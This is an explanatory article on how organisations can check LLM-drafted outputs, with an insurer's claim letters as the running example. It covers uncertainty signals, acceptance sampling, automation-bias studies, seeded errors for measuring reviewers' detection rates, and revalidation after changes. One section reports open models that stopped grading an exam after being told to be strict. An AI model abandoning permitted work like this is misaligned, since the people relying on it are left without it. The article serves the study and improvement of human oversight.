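The simplest way to gauge a model's uncertainty is to prompt the model for its confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. They scored this signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Stated confidence scored 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, while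 agreement between the first answer and three further answers scored only 0.765 and 0.790.

These are good results for stated confidence, but they are based on only nine errors from one model and eight from the other. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning also moved 4 to 9 per cent of answers across a threshold of 0.8. If the insurer sent every draft below 0.8 to a reviewer, whether some drafts were read would depend on how the question was worded. In a smaller test on biographies, which are more like letters than trivia answers are, Meyer and colleagues found only a modest difference in confidence between supported and contradicted claims.

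*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the reverse for a model that runs on Apple devices. The model's stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones because it averaged about 99 per cent. Comparing five answers to the same question worked better than any signal from a single answer, on both trivia and arithmetic problems. A program that used only features visible to users, such as length, did barely better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

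The insurer can't tell from these two studies which signal would suit its letters. To find out, it would have to collect a few hundred drafts whose errors it already knows and see which signal ranks the faulty drafts highest.

Comparing answers also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They generated 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer.

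Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between attempts but 0.46 on self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing. The other three types of detector they tested, including one that uses the model's internal activity, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

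Larger models made fewer errors that vary when the question is repeated, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to find by repeating the question.

High confidence doesn't solve the problem either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) covers only answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95 per cent. Agreement between ten attempts was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with scores of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models. A measure taken from the model's final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but an insurer that buys access to a commercial model often can't read that layer.

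Agreement between answers may be less informative when a model reasons step by step before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. The tests used two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with reasoning switched on and off, on five sets of questions. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 30 to 49 per cent.

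This is a reason to retest the trigger after any change to the model, but not to switch reasoning off, since reasoning also made the models wrong less often. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of a correct answer when reasoning was off and of a wrong one when it was on. An insurer that turned reasoning on but kept its old threshold would have sent reviewers the drafts that were more likely to be correct.

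A second model can help identify which outputs to review. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 per cent of cases. But two models that read the same faulty instruction or out-of-date policy may well agree on the wrong letter.

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models answering short questions, so the figures for a leading commercial model writing letters could be quite different. The insurer also shouldn't rely on uncertainty alone. Suppose its software flags 1,000 letters because the drafts disagree, and these contain 50 of the errors. The insurer should read them, along with a random 300 of the 9,000 unflagged letters. That sample will contain one or two errors on average and can expose mistakes that the flag misses.

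### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers faced this choice long before LLMs. Inspecting every item was slow and expensive, and some tests destroyed the item. In the 1920s engineers began to develop acceptance sampling, a method for deciding from a sample whether to accept or reject a whole batch, or lot. It became common during the Second World War.

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of a handbook from the American standards institute, describes the most common type of plan. Inspectors draw n items at random and reject the lot if more than c are defective. The insurer's rule of stopping the mailing at eight serious errors in 300 letters is a plan of this type, with n = 300 and c = 7. The insurer can use those two numbers to calculate how the rule would perform at different error rates.

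| True share of faulty letters | Chance that the mailing continues |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 3% | 32% |
| 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |

A graph of these figures is called the plan's operating characteristic curve. The designer picks two points on it. The first is at a defect rate the producer considers acceptable, here 1 per cent, and the chance of rejecting a lot with that rate is the producer's risk. The second is at a rate the consumer would find unacceptable, say 4 per cent, and the chance of accepting a lot with that rate is the consumer's risk. The insurer has a 1 per cent risk of stopping a normal month's mailing and a 9 per cent risk of letting a very bad one continue.

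The insurer might be uncomfortable with the second row of the table, which shows that the mailing still continues three times out of four when the number of faulty letters doubles from 100 to 200. A stricter rule would stop the mailing in more bad months, but also in more normal ones unless the reviewers read more letters.

The sampling plan is used to decide what happens to a lot, and a good decision doesn't require a precise error rate. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) criticises the ISO 2859 series of international standards for making “sorting good lots from bad” their core purpose. It argues that inspectors should also report a lot's actual quality and use what they already know about it.

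NIST also describes a common procedure in which inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the bad ones. If the insurer treated each day's 476 letters as a lot, read 50, and read the rest whenever it found an error, a steady error rate of 1 per cent would lead it to read every letter on about two days in five. By NIST's formulas, the reviewers would read 46 per cent of all letters and remove 46 per cent of the errors, the same share they would remove by reading that many letters at random.

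The procedure is useful when quality varies from day to day. If a bad update spoils a tenth of Tuesday's letters, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one bad letter, and the reviewers will focus on Tuesday's letters rather than Monday's.

The theory fits LLM outputs less well than factory goods. *Attribute Sampling Plans* quotes a definition of a lot as a quantity of product made “under conditions that are considered uniform for sampling purposes”. A machine that makes the same bolt all day comes close to meeting this definition. The insurer's model is further from meeting it because it writes about floods, funerals and stolen bicycles in a single morning.

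A model's errors are also likely to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. For example, it worked out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. For the other two models, a single value accounted for 81 and 86 per cent of the failures on particular problems.

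Clustered errors don't bias a random sample, but they can make a low overall error rate misleading. If a random sample of 300 letters contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 per cent, or 100 letters. If the insurer sends 100 letters a month about burst pipes, every one of them could still be wrong. Clustering also makes it risky to save time by reading 300 consecutive letters from one morning, since they may all concern the same storm and the insurer would learn little more from them than from reading a few.

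Once reviewers know where errors cluster, they can check those outputs more often. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that learned which inputs were prone to failure, tested those more often, and then weighted the results to recover the overall failure rate, much as the insurer does with refusals. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary random sampling for an equally precise estimate. This was possible because the right answers were known, so checking an output cost almost nothing, whereas the insurer has to pay someone to read each letter.

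The process that produces the letters also changes. Suppose a storm in October raises the number of refusals from 1,000 to 3,000 while the total stays at 10,000. If the error rates within the two groups don't change, the overall rate rises from 1 to 2.1 per cent, even though the model is the same. An insurer that has recorded the rates separately can calculate this as soon as it knows the new mix of letters. If the supplier replaces the model, the rates within the groups may change too, and the reviewers have to draw new samples.

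## How often reviewers catch errors

Suppose the insurer's clerks, instead of noticing every serious error in front of them, catch 7 in 10. If they examine a share r of the faulty letters and catch a share d of those, the share of errors that remains is

1 − rd.

Here d is the detection rate, and r is the share of faulty letters that someone opens. The review rate is the share of all letters that someone opens, so it can differ from r. If clerks read only the 1,000 refusals, the review rate is 10 per cent, but r is 60 per cent because refusals contain 60 of the 100 errors.

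| What the clerks read | r | d | Faulty letters that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| The 1,000 refusals | 60% | 70% | 58 |
| A random 300 letters | 3% | 70% | 98 |
| Every letter, for one minute each | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| The 1,000 refusals, for ten minutes each | 60% | 90% | 46 |

The last two rows take the same time, about 167 hours a month. Their detection rates are invented, but they illustrate how a company can stop more errors by reading a tenth of its letters slowly than by rushing through all of them. To know whether this works, the insurer would have to measure how much the extra nine minutes per letter improve detection.

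### Doctors who edit LLM drafts

Several large American health systems use LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages, and these drafts closely resemble the insurer's letters. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of such tools. In one, which used 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7 per cent of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

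In three of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, all in working hospital systems, clinicians used between 12 and 20 per cent of the drafts, though the figure later rose to about 36 per cent in one. Leaving drafts unused keeps many errors from reaching patients, but it is weak evidence that clinicians detect those errors, since a doctor who never opens a draft avoids its mistakes without having to notice them.

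*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts that clinicians used, 60 per cent below the comparison figure of 0.69. This difference cannot be treated as a detection rate, because clinicians may have used the drafts mainly for simple questions, on which the model made fewer mistakes. An LLM counted the errors, so both figures exclude any that it missed.

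Subtle failures of clinical reasoning were relatively more common in the drafts that clinicians used. For example, a draft might not tell a patient that she needed urgent care, or what to do if her symptoms got worse. To catch an omission, a busy doctor has to think beyond the message she is answering. The insurer's clerk has the same difficulty with a letter that lacks appeal instructions, because every sentence in it may be correct.

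Reviewers did better with notes produced by speech-recognition software. According to *For the record*, a review of such tools in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a drop of about seven-eighths. Misheard words often leave a sentence that makes no sense, so they may be easier to spot than a fluent LLM's mistakes. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to identify.

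Editing can also add errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an LLM's draft directly, and telling the LLM what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, and many of the edits adapted them to local practice. Giving the LLM instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. So if the insurer's clerk asks the model to "make the refusal gentler", she needs to reread the whole letter, including the sums she has already checked.

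### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers who plant errors know exactly what reviewers should catch. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One randomly chosen group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Under the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, graders did not know which group each doctor was in.

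The doctors who received flawed suggestions did significantly worse than those who received correct ones, even though all had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the average. Some of the gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave, which is hard to separate from the harm done by flawed ones because the trial had no group that worked unaided.

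An earlier experiment with mammograms shows more clearly how often experts resist a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Participants believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had set them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

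| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong. An insurer that tested its clerks only on letters without errors could therefore conclude that a trainee reviews as well as a senior handler.

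Experts can also miss errors when no AI is involved. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. It cites the extended version of Nihar Shah's survey *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review* for this result. Peer reviewers also have to judge whether a paper is new and important, and they may notice a flaw without mentioning it, but a detection rate near 1 per cent is still a reason not to assume that an expert who reads a document will find its errors.

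### The heart-sound study

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI system stops working properly in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The 48 participants, whom the researchers call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The AI was presented as a classifier, a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels, but the researchers had set its answers by hand. The study did not involve an LLM or any text.

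Participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. It was then right on 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others had to answer first and could then change their answer, a technique known as cognitive forcing.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. There were only two possible labels and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants were right whenever they rejected its answer. They therefore caught 58 per cent of its errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

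Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's didn't help. In the last block, participants who did so scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the others. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so many of them gave up a correct answer. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

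Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell earlier than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they remembered its reported 96 per cent accuracy. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. The mismatch makes it hard to tell exactly what caused the result in that block, but it didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of the first answers.

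The collapse was much faster than most real failures, and the doctors had no patient in front of them and no other test results. A clerk with a claim file has stronger evidence than someone listening for a faint murmur. But she works for months with a system that is nearly always right, and she doesn't know that anyone is studying her.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias probably explains much of the mammogram result. A related bias is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. If anchoring were the whole explanation, doctors who made a judgement before seeing the AI's answer should have been less swayed by that answer. In the heart-sound study they weren't, so deference to a system that seemed more competent than they were may have mattered more than anchoring.

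Rare errors are probably harder to catch than common ones. Schlicker and colleagues note that staying vigilant is especially difficult when a system has performed flawlessly before. In the mammogram experiment, nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. At the insurer, 1 letter in 100 has a serious error, so a clerk who spends a minute on each letter sees one about every 100 minutes. The clerks could therefore do worse than the doctors in these experiments, although none of the experiments tested an error rate as low as 1 per cent.

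Repetition makes this worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. Much of the evidence comes from programmers who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. Their work differs from reading letters, but both involve a long queue of requests that should nearly always be approved.

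Fluent language may also make reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but notes that the studies it covers didn't test it directly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users treated ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A clerk might trust a refusal because it quotes a clause number, without checking whether the clause is about floods or burst pipes.

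### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that reviewing AI output gradually makes people worse at reviewing it. In their position paper, they draw on other people's research and report no experiment of their own. They begin with an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails.

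The argument applies to the insurer, whose current claims handlers have written thousands of refusals and know from experience where a policy is tricky. Once the LLM writes the letters, the handlers only read them, and their knowledge begins to fade. New clerks never acquire that knowledge, because they have never had to work out a refusal from scratch. If the company then trains the next model on the letters its staff approved, the model learns the mistakes they missed.

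Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers measure speed and accuracy but give reviewers few tools for checking outputs. They oppose the common industry guidance that tells users to double-check outputs and treats oversight as something a company can add to a finished product. AI companies do offer ways to approve or interrupt an agent's work, but Mitchell and colleagues say these designs take too little account of how attention fades over long periods.

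Some evidence supports parts of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of sustained AI use that found weaker critical thinking and less vigilance, and Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study that raised the same concern about doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. But Kim, Deng and colleagues point to other research in which AI assistance improved people's judgement or helped them learn. A clerk may also come to know a policy very well by comparing each refusal letter with it, though not by just clicking "approve".

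No study seems to have followed the same reviewers for a year or more and measured how many planted errors they catch over time. It is reasonable to worry that overseeing a model makes people worse at catching its errors, but this effect has not been established. The insurer could collect the evidence itself by testing its clerks every few months with errors of similar difficulty.

### When review makes the result worse

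The formula 1 − rd leaves out the good letters that a reviewer spoils. Suppose the clerk reads every letter. If p is the share of letters that are faulty and f is the share of good letters that she spoils, review reduces the number of errors only when

f < pd ÷ (1 − p).

If 1 per cent of letters contain errors (p) and the clerk catches 70 per cent of those (d), the clerk must spoil fewer than about 1 in 140 good letters to fix more errors than they introduce. If a better model halves the error rate, the limit becomes about 1 in 280. A reviewer who was useful with last year's model can introduce more errors than they fix with this year's, even if they are just as careful. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a clerk who stops wrongful refusals and introduces a few misspellings would still be worth having above that limit.

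This happened in the first block of the heart-sound study. The AI was right 90 per cent of the time, and the participants who used it were right 81 per cent of the time. Even if they corrected none of its mistakes, they must have rejected about a tenth of its right answers, and more if they corrected some. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than they did unaided. Schlicker and colleagues compare both results with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone on when combinations of humans and AI are useful.

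A trial with an LLM had a similar result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Critics of human review find such results persuasive because, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains, doctors often dismiss a correct suggestion that contradicts their first impression and accept a wrong one that agrees with it.

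The diagnosis trial isn't enough reason for the insurer to remove its clerks. Physicians in the trial consulted the LLM for advice while forming their own opinions, whereas the clerks check a finished document against a file. The written cases also contained all the relevant facts, while the customer with the burst pipe may have told the insurer something on the phone that never reached the model.

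Other studies have found benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares its results with earlier trials of LLM support, which range from no significant gain to a modest one. It suggests that training and a more collaborative way of working may produce larger gains. In a study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 13 retina specialists judged answers to 21 patient questions and rated those produced by an expert and GPT-4 together higher in quality than those produced by either alone.

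Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The insurer should know which standard it is using. If 2 per cent of the clerks' own letters had errors and 1 per cent of the model's unreviewed letters do, a reviewed system with an error rate of 1.5 per cent meets the lower standard but fails the higher one.

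### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-known remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the model's answer, but the heart-sound study is evidence against relying on it. It may still suit the insurer's letters better, because a clerk who disagrees with the model about a total can add up the invoices again, while a doctor who thinks she hears a murmur has little to support her when the AI disagrees. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that judging independently could help people keep their skills, though it takes longer. The insurer might require clerks to judge first on a few large payments and see whether they catch more planted errors.

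Warnings about particular outputs worked better in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of them. One group saw only the suggestions. The other was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a score and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

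This result is encouraging, but it comes from a preprint, and the interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit. The doctors received both kinds of information together, so we can't tell from the trial whether the traffic light would have worked alone. A green light could also make a reviewer less careful about an error that all three models miss. If the insurer tried this, it should plant some errors in letters with a green light to see whether reviewers catch them.

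Links to sources can save a clerk time, but only if she opens them. Since some users treat a citation as evidence of accuracy, clerks might check a letter full of links less carefully than one without any. The insurer could test whether clerks check the links by planting a letter that offers £1,240 and links to a line in the claim file that gives £1,420. A clerk who approves it either didn't open the link or didn't compare the figures.

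Reviewers also need enough time. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who list four conditions for effective oversight: time to assess outputs, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. In a simulation that *For the record* describes, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, whereas a clerk who approves all 10,000 letters has one minute for each. Claim letters have no established time limit, but the insurer could compare detection rates at one, three and five minutes a letter and stop adding time when the rate stops rising.

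Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to keep them attentive, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding friction, which means small obstacles that make reviewers think before approving. They also recommend that companies keep people in practice at the underlying work. At the insurer, each clerk could spend one day a week writing refusals without the LLM, and could be required to type the payment from the claim file before approving a letter. These proposals are sensible and draw on research on automation, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no trial showing that they raise detection rates for LLM text. Typing the payment also wouldn't help a clerk notice a missing appeal instruction.

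Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that healthcare shouldn't depend on people's vigilance, and they look to better design to support it. The insurer can use a simple program, which doesn't get tired, to reject any letter without the appeals phone number. The clerks can then concentrate on whether the refusal is right.

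### Measuring the detection rate with seeded errors

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) advises any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard to plant known errors. He argues that a company without evidence that its reviewers catch errors doesn't have a human in the loop, using the phrase in its stricter sense.

Suppose the insurer plants 50 faulty letters over a month and the clerks catch 35. The estimated detection rate is 35 ÷ 50, or 70 per cent. With so few letters, luck has a considerable effect. A common way to calculate the range, known as the Wilson interval, is

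(d + z²/2n ± z√(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 35 out of 50, this gives about 56 to 81 per cent. If the clerks caught 70 out of 100 instead, the interval would narrow to about 60 to 78 per cent.

The insurer can use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors the clerks missed. If the clerks read every letter and caught 70 real errors with a detection rate of 70 per cent, there were probably about 100 errors, of which 30 reached customers. Given the interval for 50 planted letters, the number that reached customers could be from about 16 to 54.

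The same correction applies to a random sample. If reviewers find three errors in 300 letters, the estimated true rate is about 1.4 per cent rather than 1 per cent, because they probably missed one or two. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

These estimates are only as good as the planted errors. Suppose 25 of the 50 letters had a wrong sum, of which the clerks caught 24, and 25 lacked an appeal instruction, of which they caught 11. The overall rate is still 70 per cent. But if 80 of the insurer's 100 real errors are omissions and 20 are wrong sums, the clerks will catch about 54 of them, since

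(0.8 × 44%) + (0.2 × 96%) = 54%.

The insurer should therefore report a separate catch rate for each type of error, and take its planted errors from real mistakes that customers or senior handlers have found. Invented errors tend to be too obvious, which makes clerks look more observant than they are.

The planted letters also need to be spread out. If the insurer hid all 50 in a pile of 300, about one in six would be faulty, and the clerks would soon notice something unusual. Spread across the month's 10,000 letters, they raise the share of faulty letters only from 1 to about 1.5 per cent. Clerks should know that tests take place, but not which letters are tests. The mailing software must block every planted letter, even if a clerk approves it. Planting some good letters that look suspicious, such as one with an unusually large but correct payment, is also useful for measuring how often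 reviewers spoil good letters.

Seeding can also show what a second reviewer would add. If a second clerk also catches 70 per cent of errors, and her misses are independent of her colleague's, together they miss only 9 of the 100 errors (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). But both clerks may well overlook the same missing instructions. The second reading would then take as much work as the first and remove far fewer errors than calculated. The insurer can check by giving both clerks the same planted letters and counting how many both miss.

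*VITAL*, by Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), makes this kind of measurement part of validating an AI system. It presents a framework for AI agents in drug development, and several of its authors work at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research company IQVIA. A company first assesses how risky a use would be without any safeguards, considering how independently the system acts, whether its actions can be reversed, how easily people can trace what it did, and how it could affect patients. Human review comes afterwards, “specified as a control and validated as part of the workflow”.

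This order prevents the common mistake of assuming a detection rate without measuring it, as an insurer does when it rates its letters as low risk because a clerk reads them. Under *VITAL*, the insurer would start with the 100 faulty letters the model produces each month, and count on a reduction to 30 only after testing the clerks. The framework draws on 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts, and its developers applied it to four tasks in drug development. They acknowledge that it still needs evaluation to see whether different assessors and organisations would reach the same conclusions.

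*VITAL* also requires companies to decide which changes, such as a new model, call for a new validation. If the old model mostly got sums wrong and the new one mostly leaves things out, the clerks' detection rate could fall from 96 to 44 per cent, and the insurer would need to plant the new kinds of error to detect the drop.

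## What is done with reviewers' verdicts

Suppose the insurer holds every refusal until someone has reviewed it, and a claims handler rejects letter 4,217, which uses the flood exclusion to refuse a claim for a burst pipe. Correcting the letter protects only that customer. The insurer also needs to find out why the model wrote it, or other customers with burst pipes will get the same refusal.

### From one rejected letter to a permanent test

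The mailing software holds the letter while the handler works on it. The hold needs a time limit because the customer is waiting for her money. When the time runs out, the letter should go to a senior handler. If it went to the customer instead, in a busy week the hold would only delay letters that handlers had no time to finish.

The handler replaces the refusal with an offer of £1,420 and rereads the whole letter, because a sentence about floods may remain from the refusal. She then logs her verdict, naming the rubric item that the letter failed, quoting the faulty sentence, citing the plumber's invoice that contradicts it, and noting how serious the error is. A colleague would learn very little from "wrong exclusion" alone. To make the mistake reproducible, the log also includes the original draft, the documents the model read, and the version numbers of the model, its instructions and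 the rubric.

*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that collects records of this kind. Reviewers give their own evaluation first, then see it next to the AI's, along with the evidence and policy clause behind each AI verdict. They can flag a wrong result or faulty reasoning and explain the problem, and the tool logs their explanations to improve later evaluations. Flagging the reasoning separately is a good idea because the decision to refuse a claim can be right even when the letter gives the wrong reason, and the same reasoning may lead to a wrongful refusal next time.

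The engineers then look for the cause. Several different faults could have produced letter 4,217, and each needs a different remedy.

| Possible cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber's invoice never reached the model | Look at the documents the model read | Repair the link to the claim file |
| The search software found the flood clause but missed the one on burst pipes | Supply the right clause by hand and draft the letter again | Change the search |
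| An instruction equates water damage with flooding | Remove the sentence and draft again | Rewrite the instruction |
| The model confuses the two even with the right documents and instructions | Correct everything else and draft again | Change the model, or have people write these letters |

The engineers should change one thing at a time and produce perhaps 20 drafts with each version, because an LLM can write a different letter on each attempt. They should also search the letters already sent to customers for refusals that cite the flood exclusion. If they find 12 more burst-pipe claims among them, the insurer can reopen those claims and will also learn that its handlers approved the wrongful refusals.

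Finally, a tester adds the claim to the test set that every later version must pass. One run is not enough, because a version that still makes the mistake in one draft out of five has an 80 per cent chance of passing a single run, but only an 11 per cent chance of passing ten. The tester should also add related claims, such as one for a leaking washing machine and one for a real flood that the policy does exclude. Otherwise, a version that never refuses a claim for water damage would pass.

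If the manager had found the same letter in a spot check, she would probably have asked a handler to rewrite it. The customer would have got her £1,420, but nothing else would have changed. If the model makes this mistake in ten letters a month, it would still have wrongly refused nine other customers that month, and about ten more the month after.

These steps are sensible, but there is little research on how well they work together. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of studies on running AI systems in practice, lists open questions that include how to use experts' feedback in later monitoring.

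### Validating and refining

Besides using reviewers' verdicts to validate this month's letters, engineers can use them to refine the system, changing what it writes next. They can rewrite the model's instructions, improve the search that supplies its documents, or train the model on corrected letters. A new instruction takes minutes to write and is easy to withdraw, but it can affect every letter. Training is slower and harder to undo.

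The same verdicts can serve both purposes if the insurer uses them in the right order. It first uses the 300 letters that handlers graded in September to calculate an error rate for September's system. The engineers can then study the errors and rewrite the instructions. But they can't have the new system redraft the same 300 letters and use the result as its error rate, because they have adapted the system to those letters.

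Suppose the engineers try 20 versions of the instructions on the same 300 claims, and every version, like the old one, produces serious errors in 1 per cent of letters. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of producing 300 letters without a serious error. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 did so would be 63 per cent. The chance is probably lower in practice, because difficult claims will cause errors in several versions. Still, the engineers could easily pick a version that has a perfect score in the test but goes on to produce 100 faulty letters a month.

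They need a fresh random sample to find out, such as 300 of the letters that the chosen version writes in October. If they then use October's verdicts to refine the system, they need another sample in November. Sampling every month therefore lets them estimate the current version's error rate fairly and gives them verdicts to use in building the next one.

Results from the permanent test set can't replace that sample. The set consists mostly of claims the model once got wrong, so a version that fails 5 per cent of the tests may make far fewer errors in ordinary letters.

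### When a change calls for new validation

Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had LLMs grade a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had also graded each student's exam, and their marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best LLM set-up had an average error of 1.64 points.

The researchers then added a short introduction telling the models to be strict graders. Of 17 open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, 14 now had average errors of at least 8 points, and three of those stopped grading. Two sentences about withholding credit caused these failures. One of them, "never give partial credit", alone made two of the three models tested with it stop grading.

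The insurer's instructions could get worse in the same way. A manager who thinks the company pays too many doubtful claims might add "apply exclusions strictly", and the model might start refusing claims that the policy covers. Nobody could detect this from last month's error rate, even if the model and the claims were the same.

A change in how the company uses the system can matter just as much. If the insurer has validated letters about home insurance and starts using the same model for business policies, it has no error rate for the new letters. The engineers may not think of this as a change, because the software is the same.

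Revalidating the whole system after every edit would be impractical. After adding a sentence to the instructions, the insurer could run the test set and have handlers read 100 new refusal letters, the kind this change is most likely to affect. A new model or a new line of business calls for a full random sample and a new test of how many errors the reviewers catch. Since a supplier may update a model without changing its name, the insurer should also run the test set every week, even if no one has reported a change.

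### More outputs than people can review

In software, AI has already increased output faster than companies have added reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

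IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reported that the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from around 19 to around 84 per cent. These figures match the paper, which also reports that the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

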